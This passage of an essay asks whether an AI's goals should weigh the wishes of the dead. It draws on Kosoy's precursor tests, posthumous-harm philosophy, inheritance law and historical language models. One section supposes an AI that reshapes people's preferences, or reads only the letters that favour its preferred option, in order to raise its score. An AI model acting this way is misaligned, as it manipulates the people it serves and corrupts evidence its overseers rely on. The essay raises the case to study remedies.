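The definition also has a gap that could affect the dead. If a hypothesis already includes the facts that Good published his ideas and that the project followed from them, supposing that he kept quiet contradicts it. Kosoy's usual method gives no clear answer in such a case, so the AI might fail to recognise him as a precursor. An accurate hypothesis might well include such facts about historical people, because everything they did is already settled. Kosoy suggests that the AI also consider vaguer versions of each hypothesis that leave the person's conduct open. She has since sketched another definition that would directly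 identify which programs affect whether others run. She still lists possible holes in the precursor concept among her main concerns about the proposal.

It isn't obvious why precursors should have a say. The test measures the power to prevent the AI, so it treats a neighbour who could have accidentally set fire to the laboratory the same as an engineer who spent ten years there. Madison's idea of a debt for past improvements doesn't explain this, because the neighbour improved nothing. Yudkowsky's bargaining argument fits better, but it gives no reason to include Good, who could have stopped the AI in 1965 but can't now.

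Cats that could have chewed through a power cable are also precursors, so the AI has to distinguish humans from other agents. Kosoy suggests using the range of g expected for humans, together with a very rough model based on neuroscience. She says she has no concrete plan for building a good enough classifier, which she thinks will need contributions from outside computer science. Including the dead would also require someone to decide which of our ancestors were the first humans.

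### Keeping only the people in a feedback loop

Kosoy later added a test that would let the AI assist its user in particular, instead of every human who ever lived. The test selects the precursor in the tightest feedback loop with the AI. It measures the AI's effect on a person by how much the person's later observations would reveal about the AI's action at some moment if that action had been random. It measures the person's effect on the AI in the same way. The user is, roughly, the person who completes the loop soonest after the AI starts, such as someone at the keyboard who sees the AI's output and answers it within seconds.

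| Person | Could have prevented this exact AI | Time to complete a loop with it |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer at the keyboard | Yes | Seconds |
| A newspaper reader in another country | Probably | Days or months |
| A member of an uncontacted tribe | Possibly, by accident | Years, if ever |
| I. J. Good | Yes | Never |
| The fourteenth-century villager | Almost certainly, by accident | Never |
| A child born after the system starts | No | Some time after her birth |

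Designers could widen the group by allowing more time for the loop. A limit of a few seconds would leave only the engineer, while a limit of several years might include most people alive. The dead would be excluded however long the limit, because the loop requires the AI to influence the person. The child is excluded even if her loop is very tight, because she couldn't have prevented an AI that existed before she did.

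Kosoy's reasons for the test are technical. An AI that only has to find the person at the keyboard can use a cruder method of telling humans from other agents. The test excludes the dead as a side effect, and she does not argue that they lack a claim to be consulted. It would also exclude babies and uncontacted tribes unless the designers set a generous limit.

Goodin's later work *Proximity Principle, Adieu* suggests why closeness to the AI is a poor moral test. He argues that electorates consist mostly of people who live near one another because neighbours used to have the most frequent, wide-ranging, deep and certain dealings with each other. Distance mattered only as a rough guide to those dealings. Now that governments strongly affect people far away, he thinks those people should have votes as well. By the same reasoning, a farmer whose land the AI floods has a better claim than a technician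 who happens to sit in front of it. Goodin's argument still wouldn't help the villager, because she can have no further dealings with anyone.

If the test picks the wrong people, the mistake could be hard to undo. Kosoy says that once the AI is confident it has found its precursors and classified them correctly, it will defer to its users only as far as the resulting utility function requires. People outside the group might then be unable to get themselves added.

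### People whose minds the AI cannot change

Another reason to consult the dead is that nobody can manipulate them. Suppose designers score an AI by how satisfied people are with the world it produces, given the preferences they have by then. The AI can serve people's present preferences, which is difficult, or it can change people so that they want only a warm room and a bowl of soup.

| What the AI does | Score by people's present preferences | Score by their later preferences |
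|---|---|---|
| Serves present preferences | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Reshapes people to be easily pleased | 0.2 | 1.0 |

An AI scored by people's later preferences gets 1.0 for reshaping people and 0.6 for helping them, so it will reshape them, even though this leaves them much worse off by their own present standards. If the designers score it by present preferences instead, it gets 0.6 for helping and 0.2 for reshaping, so it will help.

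Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a remedy of this kind. His AI would learn human values statistically, and its three-input utility function could judge outcomes at one time from the perspective of people living at another. Designers could have the AI judge the world of 2050 by the values people held in 2030, so changing people's minds in 2040 would not improve its score. Hibbard connects a related problem, in which an agent's utility function becomes inconsistent with its definition, to what the researcher Stuart Armstrong called "motivated value selection".

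In a 2020 paper with Jan Leike, Laurent Orseau and Shane Legg, Armstrong defined two properties that would keep an AI from interfering with what it learns about its goals. A learning process is *unriggable* if the AI can't steer it towards goals that are easier to achieve. It is *uninfluenceable* if the AI learns its goals only by discovering facts about its environment that its actions don't determine. Any uninfluenceable process is also unriggable. The learning process of the AI in the table has neither property, because the AI's actions determine what people will want.

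What a dead person wanted was settled before the AI existed, which makes it an ideal fact for an uninfluenceable process to discover. Consulting the dead could therefore discourage the AI from manipulating the living. Suppose the dead hold a share *w* of the total weight and would judge the two options as people do now. Reshaping the living then scores 0.2*w* + 1.0(1 − *w*), or 1 − 0.8*w*, which is less than the other option's 0.6 only if *w* is more than half. If everyone who has ever lived gets an equal vote, the dead hold about 93% of the weight and reshaping scores 0.26, so the AI has no reason to try it. If the dead hold one-fifth of the weight, reshaping scores 0.84 and the AI goes ahead.

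But this is a reason to use the dead, and it gives them no claim of their own. A list of goals that nobody can edit would be just as hard to manipulate, and writing it would not require anyone to care what the villager wanted. The calculation also assumes that the dead would object to reshaping people, but some of them might approve of a contented, undemanding population.

### Fixed minds and changeable estimates

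The AI can't change what the villagers wanted, but it can change its estimate of what that was. Suppose 100 letters about the forest survive. Seventy of the writers wanted to keep it and thirty wanted to clear it, and clearing it would be easier for the AI. If designers define the villagers' wish as the majority view in the letters the AI has read, it can read only the thirty letters that favor clearing and report that the villagers were unanimous. It could also mistranslate an old word, or let the other seventy rot.

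A better method would account for how the AI chose the letters. Thirty letters in favour of clearing the forest prove very little if the AI went looking for them. An AI that reasoned properly about its own search couldn't expect to push its estimate in a direction it had chosen beforehand, because it would already have allowed for what it was likely to find. So the danger comes from using a crude rule to interpret the evidence. This matters more with the dead, because a living person can complain if the AI misunderstands them. Although the AI can't pressure a dead villager into changing her mind, she can't write another letter to correct its mistakes.

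### A snapshot of the living

Designers could protect living people's preferences in the same way, by using a snapshot of their minds from just before the system started. PreDCA does this by taking the user to be the person as they were before the AI existed, though its AI may predict how that user would act in future. Kosoy points out that even taking people apart would not change which programs had been running beforehand. In the example, a snapshot gives all the weight to present preferences, so reshaping people scores 0.2 whether or not the designers consult the dead.

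A snapshot is therefore as fixed as a dead person's mind, but the AI may influence the evidence about it. If the AI interviews people a year after it starts, it has to separate what they wanted before from what it has since led them to want. This problem doesn't arise with the villager, because the AI could not have influenced anything the villager wrote or said. Designers could reduce the problem by using only evidence from before the AI started, but they would lose the chance to ask people what they had meant.

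Earlier AI systems pose a bigger problem. By the time a very capable system starts, its predecessors may have spent years advising people, and a snapshot would preserve any effect they had on people's opinions. Designers could avoid this by choosing an earlier date for the snapshot, but it would then include people who had died before the system started.

Snapshots also become outdated, because people's values change for good reasons as well as bad ones. Hibbard discusses how AI systems could adapt to an evolving humanity. If designers allow updates to the snapshot, the AI regains a reason to influence how people change. If they don't, the values of dead people will eventually govern the living, as Jefferson feared. Designers could accept only the changes that people in the snapshot would have approved of, but they would then have to decide how to treat the values of a child born in 2040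 who loves the forest because the AI taught her its history.

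## Whether the dead have interests that an AI could respect or defeat

Felling the old forest would not change anything the fourteenth-century villager saw or felt. But if it could still be bad for her, she would have a stake in what the AI does, and the test based on whom the AI affects would no longer exclude her. A *posthumous interest* is a person's interest that events after their death can fulfil or defeat. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone has such interests, and those who believe in them disagree about when the harm occurs.

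### The missing subject

Epicurus argued that death is nothing to us, because while we exist it has not come, and once it comes we no longer exist. Heathwood (2025), in *Posthumous Harm*, a survey of the debate, explains how the argument also applies to events after death. Suppose the AI fells the forest in 2031, and the villager died in 1350. By 2031 the villager no longer exists to be harmed by the loss, and while the villager was alive, the trees were still standing.

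The argument relies on the Existence Requirement, the principle that an event can be bad in itself for someone at a given time only if that person exists then. The cause of a harm can still come before its victim exists. If a company dumps toxic waste near a house where a child will be born two years later, the dumping may harm him, because he will exist when he falls ill. But the villager will never exist again if there is no afterlife, as participants in the debate assume.

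Whether the dead have interests also depends on what makes a life go well. Hedonists think that only pleasure and pain are ultimately good or bad for people, so nothing that happens after the villager's death can be good or bad for her. Desire theorists think it is good for people to get what they want, and many people want things that can happen only after they die. Objective list theorists think some things are good or bad for people whatever they want. Suppose false beliefs are among the bad things, and the villager died sure that the forest would stand for ever. If the AI cuts it down, her belief was false, and her life went worse in that respect. So two of the three main theories can allow posthumous interests, although Heathwood's impression is that most people, when asked, deny that events after a person's death can harm that person.

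### Harm that nobody notices

The main argument for posthumous interests starts with the interests of living people. *Harm and Self-Interest* (Feinberg, 1977) distinguishes the fulfilment of a want, which happens when what a person wants comes about, from the satisfaction people usually feel when they believe it has. Someone can have her want fulfilled and feel nothing, or feel satisfied when it hasn't been fulfilled because her friends have lied to her. Feinberg thought that people's interests lie mainly in fulfilment. If strangers in a remote part of the country made him an object of scorn by spreading lies about him, they would damage his interest in his reputation even if he never found out.

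He then compares three cases:

- **Case A.** A man spends thirty years building an institution. It collapses in disgrace a month before he dies, but his friends hide the news and he dies contented.
- **Case B.** The institution is healthy when he dies. It begins to founder a month later and collapses within a year, and his reputation goes with it.
- **Case C.** The same thing happens, but the cause is a group of people who break solemn promises they made to him and spread lies about him.

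Feinberg expects most people to agree that the collapse in Case A harms the man. He sees no relevant difference in Case B, since the man is equally unaware of the collapse. In Case C, people have also betrayed the man, and Feinberg asks who the victim could be if not him.

The obvious difference between Cases A and B is that the man in Case A still exists. In 1977 Feinberg responded to this difference by suggesting that the true victims of harm are interests, some of which outlive their owners. *The interests of the dead* (2006) quotes his comparison of these surviving interests to the debts and claims of an estate. Heathwood recounts that Feinberg had abandoned the idea by 1984 because it treated each interest as "a little person in its own right".

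Feinberg thought that only some interests can survive a person's death. The villager's hope of walking under the trees in old age ended when she died, because only she could have fulfilled it. The interests he thought could survive include a person's interest in a good reputation, the success of a cause and the welfare of people they love. The villager's wish for her great-grandchildren to flourish is one of these, and perhaps so is her wish for the forest to remain.

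### Harm to the person who was alive

In 1984 the philosopher George Pitcher gave a different answer, which Feinberg adopted and is now standard. Pitcher argued that the victim is the "ante-mortem person", the woman as she was when alive, and that the felling is bad for her during her life. *George Pitcher on the Misfortunes of the Dead* (Hauskeller, 2017) explains and criticises this view.

Pitcher's example is Bishop Berkeley, whose son William died at 14. Suppose William had an inherited condition that was certain to kill him young. Berkeley wanted his son to live, so it was a misfortune for him to be the father of a boy who would die young. It would have been a misfortune for him during his lifetime even if he had died first and never found out.

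Pitcher held that William's death harms his father without causing anything in the past, and he thought backward causation absurd. Heathwood explains why the view doesn't require it with an example. Mia smokes a cigarette and announces that it is her last. Five years later she smokes another. The second cigarette makes it true that the first was not her last, but it doesn't affect the first cigarette. In the same way, felling the forest in 2031 would make it true that the villager, in 1349, had a wish that was going to fail. Luper, in *Retroactive Harms and Wrongs*, also rejects backward causation but holds that some events after people's deaths are bad for them while they are alive.

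Hauskeller doubts that this avoids the problem. If it was already true in 1349 that someone would fell the forest in 2031, he thinks the felling was bound to happen. If it was not yet true, the felling itself must harm the villager almost seven centuries earlier, which is backward causation after all.

Defenders can answer both halves of the objection. Something that will happen doesn't have to happen. Mia could have refused the second cigarette, and then it would have been true all along that the first was her last. Alternatively, someone who thinks the future is open can say that the villager's wish becomes a failed wish only in 2031. Heathwood allows that this view may have serious problems, but denies that it involves backward causation. A woman whose husband dies abroad becomes a widow the moment he dies, although nothing has travelled from him to her.

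Hauskeller's other objection is harder to meet. He imagines that he has written a masterpiece, which somebody destroys after his death. Two centuries later a hidden copy turns up and makes him famous, and after a thousand years everyone forgets him again. On Pitcher's view, his life seems to turn from good to bad to good to bad, long after it ended. On the same view, an AI that managed the forest for ten thousand years could affect the villager's life each time it felled or replanted the trees.

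Pitcher could reply that her life has one value, which depends on everything that ever happens to the forest, and that people don't yet know what it is. But then nobody could say how well anyone's life had gone until the forest and everything else the person cared about could no longer change. Aristotle made this easier to accept by holding that events after death affect people much less than similar events during their lives. In *Posthumous Repugnancy* (2022), Kultgen argues that if posthumous harm is possible, so is a conclusion repugnant enough to make us reject the idea, though he doubts that he will persuade its most committed defenders.

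Some philosophers avoid dating the harm to the villager's lifetime by rejecting the Existence Requirement. Frugé, for instance, argues that people can have well-being after they die, because some of our central moral ideas and practices make no sense otherwise. On this view, the felling harms her in 2031, when it happens. That date seems natural, but the harm then has no living subject, which was Epicurus's objection.

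### Two philosophers who deny posthumous harm

Ernest Partridge, who criticised Feinberg's 1977 paper, denied that the living owe the dead anything in the strict sense. *The interests of the dead* quotes his objection that this idea commits people to saying "We owe X to P, and there is no P". Partridge thought that an interest needs somebody who can gain or lose something, and the dead can do neither. He admitted that Feinberg had closely linked the case of the dead to that of living people who never learn of a wrong done to them. Rather than accept that lies harm the dead, he concluded that lies which never affect a living victim in any way don't harm that victim either.

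That conclusion is the weak point in his position. The philosopher Thomas Nagel described a man whose friends betray him and whom people ridicule and despise behind his back while being polite to his face. If the man never notices or suffers for it, Partridge has to say that they have done him no harm. Most people would pity the man as well as blame his friends. As for Partridge's point that there is no P, P did once exist, and it is possible to stand in some relations to people who no longer exist, as historians do when they remember and criticise Jefferson.

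Hauskeller accepts this point but distinguishes wronging people from harming them. He compares wronging people to remembering them, which doesn't require them to be there, and harming them to kicking them, which does. So he thinks breaking a promise to the dead wrongs them without harming them. He accepts the same result for the living, and says that if his wife had a secret affair, she would wrong him but not harm him unless he found out. Partridge also thought it wrong to slander the dead or break promises to them. His reason was that the living need to make wills and promises that will outlast them, and can rely on these only if people respect the wishes of the dead.

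James Stacey Taylor attacks Pitcher's argument more directly. He accepts that later events can make earlier descriptions true, as with Mia's cigarette. But a change in how we may describe someone's past need not harm them, and he thinks defenders still have to show that later events can make someone worse off in this way.

In reply, Heathwood adds the principle that a person who has a frustrated desire at some time is worse off at that time because of it. Everyone should agree that felling the forest makes the villager's wish in 1349 a frustrated one. Together, these claims imply that she was worse off in 1349. The reply is valid, but Taylor has no reason to accept the principle, because he is a hedonist and thinks that a frustrated desire is bad for people only if it affects their experience.

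So the dispute again depends on the theory of well-being, on which philosophers have reached no consensus. They can't easily settle that theory first and then apply it to the dead, because their views about the dead influence which theory they accept. For example, the desire theorist Mark Overvold found posthumous harm so implausible that he changed his theory to exclude it. He counted only desires for events that can't happen unless the person exists at the time.

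The legal scholar Don Herzog argues in his book *Defaming the Dead* that the dead have interests. In a review, Williams (2018) doubts that the book's arguments will fully change anyone's mind. Williams allows that people who were certain the dead have no interests may become less certain, but thinks uncertainty is not enough to justify the changes in the law that Herzog wants. Dennis could reply that uncertainty only reduces the weight of each dead person's vote, but this assumes that a person with interests should have a vote, which is a separate claim.

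### Wishes that a person no longer has

Pitcher's view also requires past wishes to matter. According to an edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on death, the dead have only past desires, and living people usually ignore their own past desires.

The philosopher R. M. Hare labelled preferences by when someone has them and what time they concern. Rønnow-Rasmussen adapts the scheme in *Preference-utilitarianism and Past Preferences*. Wanting to be warm at this moment is a *now-for-now* preference. Wanting your doctor to be honest with you tomorrow is a *now-for-future* preference, which tomorrow becomes a *past-for-now* preference, an old wish about the present. The villager's wish about today's forest is a past-for-now preference almost seven centuries old.

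The philosopher Richard Brandt gave an example that suggests such wishes don't count. His six-year-old son has decided to celebrate his fiftieth birthday by riding a roller coaster. If the son no longer wants to when the day comes, nobody would think he should ride it for the sake of the boy he used to be.

Derek Parfit noticed that we want many things only on the condition that we still want them when the time comes. Someone who plans to go for a walk this evening usually wants to go only if she still feels like it by then. If she doesn't, staying at home defeats no wish of hers. The boy's wish was probably like this, but wishes about burial are not, since nobody asks to be buried beside their husband only if they still want it at the funeral.

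That explains the ordinary case but doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose the son, as a boy, had insisted that he wanted the ride at fifty even if he hated the idea by then. Putting a reluctant fifty-year-old on a roller coaster still doesn't seem kind. Perhaps the difference is that the son changed his mind and the villager never did. But Heathwood points out that ignoring the son's wish would still seem all right if he had lost it through a blow to the head.

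People are less sure whether someone's past values should count when that person has dementia. In *Remaining True to Ourselves*, Franklin-Hall (2024) asks whether carers should consider values that a patient lost through the disease, although people don't ordinarily use someone's abandoned values to decide what is best for that person. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*, the prevailing view, especially in law, favours "substituted judgment" for patients who were once competent, which means trying to reach the decision the patient would have made, using their past values as evidence.

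Unlike the man on the roller coaster and the dementia patient, the villager has no present feelings that could conflict with her earlier wish. Honouring it would not require overruling her present self, so the dead are a simpler case than the living in this respect. Any harm would fall on other people, such as those who need houses.

CEV complicates the distinction between changing one's mind and dying, because it would discard wishes that the villager kept until her death but would have given up after reflection. It might be hard to tell which wishes she would have given up, even with complete knowledge of her. Krister Bykvist discusses the weight of people's earlier wishes in *The Moral Relevance of Past Preferences* (2003). In *Jagträd och välfärd* (2018), he describes someone who would prefer a philosopher's life if she became a philosopher and a pianist's if she became a pianist. The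 villager might likewise have come to love the forest more if she had become its warden and less if she had become a builder.

### Whether past wishes should weigh as much as present ones

Rønnow-Rasmussen asks how past preferences should count for preference utilitarians, who judge acts by how far they fulfil people's preferences, weighted by strength. Suppose Tom has inherited his parents' house and doesn't mind whether he sells it. His sister used to strongly oppose a sale but now favours one, though less strongly. If past and present preferences count equally, Tom should keep the house, which would frustrate his sister's current preference to satisfy one she has given up.

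His other example is a choice between a world of beings who are getting the experiences they want and a world with no living beings that contains what people now dead wanted it to contain. If the preferences of the dead were strong enough in total, the equal-weight rule would favour the second world. An AI that took its goals from the 109 billion dead could face a less extreme version of this choice whenever the living needed land that the dead had wanted to keep as it was.

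Preference utilitarians could give past wishes less weight, but Rønnow-Rasmussen finds no satisfactory reason for the discount. If fulfilling a preference is good in itself, it is hard to see why the preference's age should make fulfilling it less good. He also rejects counting past preferences only when they don't compete with present ones, because something good in itself should remain good when something else competes with it. Designers who aren't defending a theory of intrinsic value could still use past preferences to break ties. This rule would save the forest if the living were indifferent, but not if they wanted the land.

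A thought experiment of Parfit's suggests another reason to give past wishes little weight. He imagines waking in hospital, unsure whether he had a ten-hour operation yesterday or will have a one-hour operation today. The pain is equally intense in either case, and he won't remember it afterwards. Most people in his place would hope they had already had the longer operation. If harms matter less once they are over, and the harm of felling the forest falls on the villager in 1349, that harm may be real without giving anyone a reason to prevent it.

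Heathwood mentions several doubts about this. A bystander might not share the patient's preference for past over future pain, and the preference may be rational for pain but not for a frustrated wish. The cases also differ in practice, because Parfit's patient can do nothing about yesterday's operation, while designers can still decide whether the villager's wish fails.

### Wishes about one's own life and wishes about the world

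Parfit's example of a stranger shows that it isn't always good for people to get what they want. He imagines meeting someone with what doctors believe is a fatal disease and strongly wanting her to recover. They never meet again, and she later recovers without his knowing. It is hard to believe that her recovery made his life go better, so Parfit suggests that desire theorists should count only people's desires about their own lives.

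This restriction allows a posthumous interest in lying undisturbed beside one's husband, which is about one's own life, or at least one's own remains, but excludes an interest in peace in a distant country. Heathwood mentions another possible rule, which would count people's aims rather than everything they want. A man who pays for his own tombstone has made its survival one of his aims, but Parfit did nothing to cure the stranger, so the cure was not one of his. The table applies these ideas to people who died in 1350.

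| Wish | How it ended | Would its failure harm the person? |
|---|---|---|
| To lie undisturbed in her grave | She died | Yes, if posthumous harm is possible |
| To enter a convent | She changed her mind | Probably not |
| To have the woods he tended all his life remain | He died | Probably, since they were his life's work |
| To have the forest remain, though she never did anything to protect it | She died | Only if wishes about the wider world count |
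| To have a stranger recover | He died | Not on Parfit's view |

The people who held the forest sacred probably have a better case than its casual admirers, because many of them organised their lives around it. But an AI's goals also cover gene editing, pensions and the settlement of other planets, and few of the dead had aims concerning any of these. The easiest posthumous interests to defend are therefore narrow ones, in people's graves, reputations, families and work. A dead person has an interest in most of what an AI might do only if wishes about the world in general count, and Parfit's example makes that doubtful.

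### Wills, graves and trusts

Existing law and custom give the dead some protection, and the interests of the living explain a good deal of it. Courts enforce wills, which reassures people who are writing one now and benefits their heirs. Burial wishes receive weaker protection. In England, for example, instructions about one's own burial do not legally bind the executors, though most families try to follow them. This difference would be strange if the law mainly served the dead, because a person's body seems at least as much their own concern as their savings. It makes more sense if the law mainly serves the living, since heirs can sue over a will but the dead cannot sue over their burial.

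Limits on trusts fit the same explanation. The traditional rule in English and American law let people tie up the future ownership of property for roughly the lifetime of someone already alive, plus 21 years. The 21 years are close to the 19 that Thomas Jefferson allowed for a generation's laws and debts. England now uses a fixed period of 125 years, and some American states, including South Dakota, have removed the limit for many trusts. Charitable trusts, which serve the public, can usually last indefinitely, but a court can redirect the money if the original purpose becomes impossible.

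The law on slander is less consistent. Herzog begins *Defaming the Dead* with the prosecution of Lewis Pickering in the English court of Star Chamber for defaming the dead, and says that it can still be a crime in the United States. But the common law let no one sue over it, so the state could punish the liar even though the dead person had no claim against him. A claim ended when either party died, and courts held that surviving relatives had suffered no wrong of their own, even if the lies had harmed them.

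The interests of the living don't easily explain every case. Suppose a dying woman asks her only companion to burn her diaries, and he promises to. Nobody else knows about the promise. If he publishes them instead, he will make money, readers will enjoy them, and people will trust deathbed promises as much as before. Publishing them still seems wrong. Partridge could say that breaking the promise weakens the man's own respect for promises, but that seems a minor part of what is wrong with it. Feinberg would say that publishing the diaries harms the woman who trusted the man.

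Lukas Meyer, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on intergenerational justice, defends a position that doesn't assume the dead can be harmed. While the woman was alive, she had a right that her companion keep his promise about the time after her death. Meyer argues that a duty like his can outlast the person it was owed to. The man is still alive to carry it out, so the argument doesn't require the dead woman to have rights or interests now. Meyer applies similar reasoning to the victims of past injustice. The living can't compensate them, but they can offer symbolic compensation, such as a memorial, to show that they would provide real compensation if they could.

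Surviving duties could bind an AI. If a government had promised the last followers of the forest's religion that it would protect the trees, an AI it later put in charge of public land would have a strong reason to keep that promise, and could do so without extrapolating anyone's volition. But most of the dead received no promises about the distant future, and nobody promised the villager a part in choosing an AI's goals.

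### From having an interest to having a say

An AI could protect graves, correct slanders and keep old promises for the sake of the dead while taking its goals entirely from the living. Similarly, an executor can carry out a dead woman's will without asking what she would have thought of a new tax, and a historian can defend her reputation without giving her a vote. Even among the living, a child's interest in good schools gives adults a duty to provide them, but it doesn't by itself entitle the child to vote on the school budget.

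To get from the dead having interests to their having a say, Dennis needs a further premise, such as this version of the all-affected principle: *anyone whose interests a decision could fulfil or defeat has a claim to a say in it, even if they can no longer take part or experience the result*. If the dead have interests, this premise would give the villager a claim to a say in any decision that could defeat hers.

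Bengtson is the most likely supporter of that premise. He noticed that writers on the all-affected principle had focused on future people, and his argument that laws can still apply to the dead doesn't require posthumous harm. But the title of one of his later papers proposes a different basis for democratic inclusion, "related, not affected or subjected". If being related means dealing with one another as members of a society, it would be harder to include a woman who died in 1350.

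A dead inventor who had cared about his patents might have a stake under Angell's definition, if posthumous harm is possible. Lagerspetz would exclude the dead whatever their interests, because they can't take political action. Jefferson would probably have excluded them too. Pitcher and Feinberg could include or exclude the dead, because they were explaining how events harm people, not who should govern.

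Under Tännsjö's way of measuring stakes, the premise could matter a lot even if each dead person had only a tiny interest. Suppose 3,000 families want homes where the forest stands, and each again has a stake of 5, for a total of 15,000. If felling the forest made the lives of two million dead believers worse by 0.01 each, their total would be 20,000, which outweighs the families' stake. Someone who agreed with Aristotle that events after death matter much less could use a smaller number, but even at 0.001, 15 million believers would equal the families.

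Some desire theorists could reach a similar conclusion without a principle about democracy. If people's interests consist in getting what they want, an AI can give weight to the villager's interests only by giving weight to her wishes, so caring about her looks much like consulting her. But she would have a say in most of an AI's goals only if all her informed wishes counted, including those about the world in general. Preference utilitarians who count anyone's wishes about anything could accept that. They would also have to accept that Parfit was better off when the stranger recovered, and that an empty world could be the right choice if enough dead people had wanted what was in it.

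## Whether the volition of the dead can be known

An AI would have to find out what the dead wanted before it could weigh their wishes against the needs of the living. For the fourteenth-century villager, it would have to learn what she believed and wanted while she was alive, work out what she would want if she knew more and had reflected further, and check its answer. It could succeed at one of these tasks and fail at another. For instance, her neighbours' testimony might establish that she thought the forest was holy, but not what she would think of it after studying ecology.

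### Who left records

Most of the dead left no account of their thoughts. The table gives rough estimates of how many adults could read or write. The Roman figure follows William Harris's *Ancient Literacy* (1989). The first two English figures follow David Cressy's *Literacy and the Social Order* (1980) and are based largely on who could sign their own name. Historians get the figures for the 1750s from signatures in marriage registers, and Our World in Data publishes the world estimates.

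| Place and period | Adults who could read or write |
|---|---|
| Roman Empire | Probably under 15% |
| England, about 1500 | About 10% of men and 1% of women |
| England, early 1640s | About 30% of men and 10% of women |
| England, 1750s | About 60% of men and 35–40% of women |
| World, 1820 | About 12% |
| World, today | About 87% |

The Population Reference Bureau's figures imply that roughly 100 billion of the 117 billion people ever born were born by 1820. Most of those who survived childhood could not write, and most of what the literate ones wrote has rotted or burned.

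The people who did leave writings were not typical. Suppose one-tenth of the people who lived near the forest left some, and 30% of these writers wanted to keep the trees. Many of the writers were landowners who could sell the timber. If the AI assumes that everyone else was split the same way, it will estimate support for the forest at 30%. But the writings don't show what the other 90% of people wanted, so real support could have been anywhere from 3%, if none of them wanted to keep the trees, to 93%, if all of them did. More letters from the same families would make the AI surer about those families but would not narrow the range.

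Records can also make the dead look kinder than they were. Yudkowsky considers the possibility that only a fifth of people are nice, which would be enough to account for all the famous examples, since people like to pass those stories on. He notes that ordinary people rarely get into the history books.

A few people who couldn't write still left detailed evidence of their views. Between 1318 and 1325, Bishop Jacques Fournier questioned suspected heretics and witnesses in the Pyrenees, including peasants from the village of Montaillou. His clerks recorded what they said about God, the soul and one another. But the villagers knew that a wrong answer could send them to prison or the stake, and the clerks translated their words into Latin.

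| Person | What survives | What an AI could infer | What it could not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas Jefferson | Thousands of letters, and public writings | His opinions on many subjects, and how some of them changed | What he kept to himself |
| A woman in an English parish register, buried in 1671 | The dates of her baptism, marriage and burial | Her probable religion, work and way of life | Whether she shared her neighbours' views |
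| A woman who died in 9000 BCE | Perhaps her bones and a few objects | Her diet and injuries, and how people buried her | Her language, her gods and nearly all her opinions |

English parishes began keeping registers in 1538, so the fourteenth-century villager would not appear in one. At best, her name might be in the manor court rolls because she paid a fine for taking wood from the forest. An AI could infer from this either that she cared little for the trees or that she needed the wood to keep warm.

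### Models of past centuries

Historians fill such gaps by inference, and language models might help them do it on a larger scale. These are programs that learn to predict text from very large amounts of it. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProgressGym*, built 18 of them to stand in for people of nine different centuries. They wanted AI systems to learn how human values change, so that the systems would not make today's moral mistakes permanent. They worked as follows:

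1. They collected 38 gigabytes of text dated between 1221 and 2022.
2. They used a small language model to clean it, correct scanning errors and put older writing into modern English.
3. They took two sizes of Llama 3, a model that Meta had already trained on modern text, and trained a copy of each further on the writing of each century.
4. They taught the copies to answer questions, using about 3,000 examples chosen to suit any period and any set of values.
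5. They tested the models with a set of 5,104 moral questions and turned the answers into 19 scores.

The models' worldviews grew less alike as the centuries between them increased, with some exceptions. On basic moral questions, the models of all nine centuries gave similar answers. Qiu and colleagues suggest that some parts of morality have been fairly stable throughout history. But the models would also have given similar answers if the extra training had left most of Llama's modern morality in place. The researchers acknowledge that the models have a limited ability to reflect how values changed.

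One of their examples shows the problem. When they asked a thirteenth-century model about God and the King, part of its answer was "In many monarchies, the King is often considered to be appointed by God". A modern encyclopaedia might describe medieval belief this way, but a medieval believer would more likely say that God appointed the King.

The sources are also narrow. Nearly all the documents are in English, and about two-thirds of the text comes from a single collection of legal and official papers. In a separate analysis, GPT-4 rated sample texts for qualities such as religion and liberalism, and a simpler program learned to reproduce the ratings. For thirteenth-century texts, the program matched GPT-4's ratings of liberalism and belief in progress less accurately than a single fixed score would have. The experiments also do not check the models against real people of the time. When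 they test whether an AI can follow changing values, they take the correct answer for each century from that century's model.

Other projects avoid starting from a modern model by training one from scratch on text from before a cutoff date. According to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), telling a modern model to act as though it lived earlier does not reliably remove its later knowledge. The table lists some of the largest from-scratch projects and one that isn't in English. A token is a word or part of a word.

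| Model | Training text | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 54 billion tokens of English | 1913 |
| Talkie | 260 billion tokens of English | 1930 |
| Ranke-4B | 80 billion tokens | Several, from 1913 to 1946 |
| Wieszcz-XIX | 3.1 billion words of Polish | 1918 |

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) describe in *A Language Model from 1913* how they built TypewriterLM and tested it and several similar models on 1,744 historical events. The most accurate version of TypewriterLM gave the right year and some correct further detail for 6.2% of the events before its cutoff, compared with 34.5% for Talkie on the events before its own. Both models rarely showed any knowledge of later events, but some information leaked in. For example, information about the American Civil Rights Act of 1964 leaked into TypewriterLM because library catalogues can date every volume of a journal to the year the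 journal began.

A leaked event is easy to spot because its date is known. Luo and colleagues warn that social values from after 1913 could also have leaked in and would be hard to detect. We have no definitive record of people's views in 1913 to compare them with.

TypewriterLM also inherits the bias of the records. Books from Harvard's library make up 97.68% of its training text, most of it from the nineteenth century. The proceedings of the Old Bailey, the London criminal court where servants and labourers gave evidence, make up 0.07%. Luo and colleagues say the model reflects "one possible 1913 worldview".

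Such models could give historians a rough idea of what people who got into print took for granted. They show much less about what anyone would have concluded after reflection. The basic model in *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), for example, only continues text, and a likely continuation might be a sermon or an insult. A model of the fourteenth century trained from scratch would also have far less text to learn from. Qiu and colleagues could go back to 1221 partly because they started with a model already trained on modern writing.

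### Predictions that people's own answers can test

Opinion surveys provide the independent check that the historical models lack. In *AI-Augmented Surveys* (2023), Junsol Kim and Byungkyu Lee used the General Social Survey, which has recorded American adults' opinions since 1972. They trained language models on answers from 68,846 people to 3,110 questions, then used the models to predict answers withheld from training.

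The models did well on questions the survey had asked in other years. Given one person who agreed with a statement and one who disagreed, they ranked the first as more likely to agree 86% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Their estimates of how many people held each opinion correlated at 0.98 with the real figures. For questions the models had never seen, the ranking accuracy fell to 73% and the correlation to 0.67.

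Many of the people who answered in 1972 have since died, so in a modest way this is research into the opinions of the dead. But the models had those people's answers to other questions, and nobody has comparable data for generations that died before scientific polling began in the 1930s.

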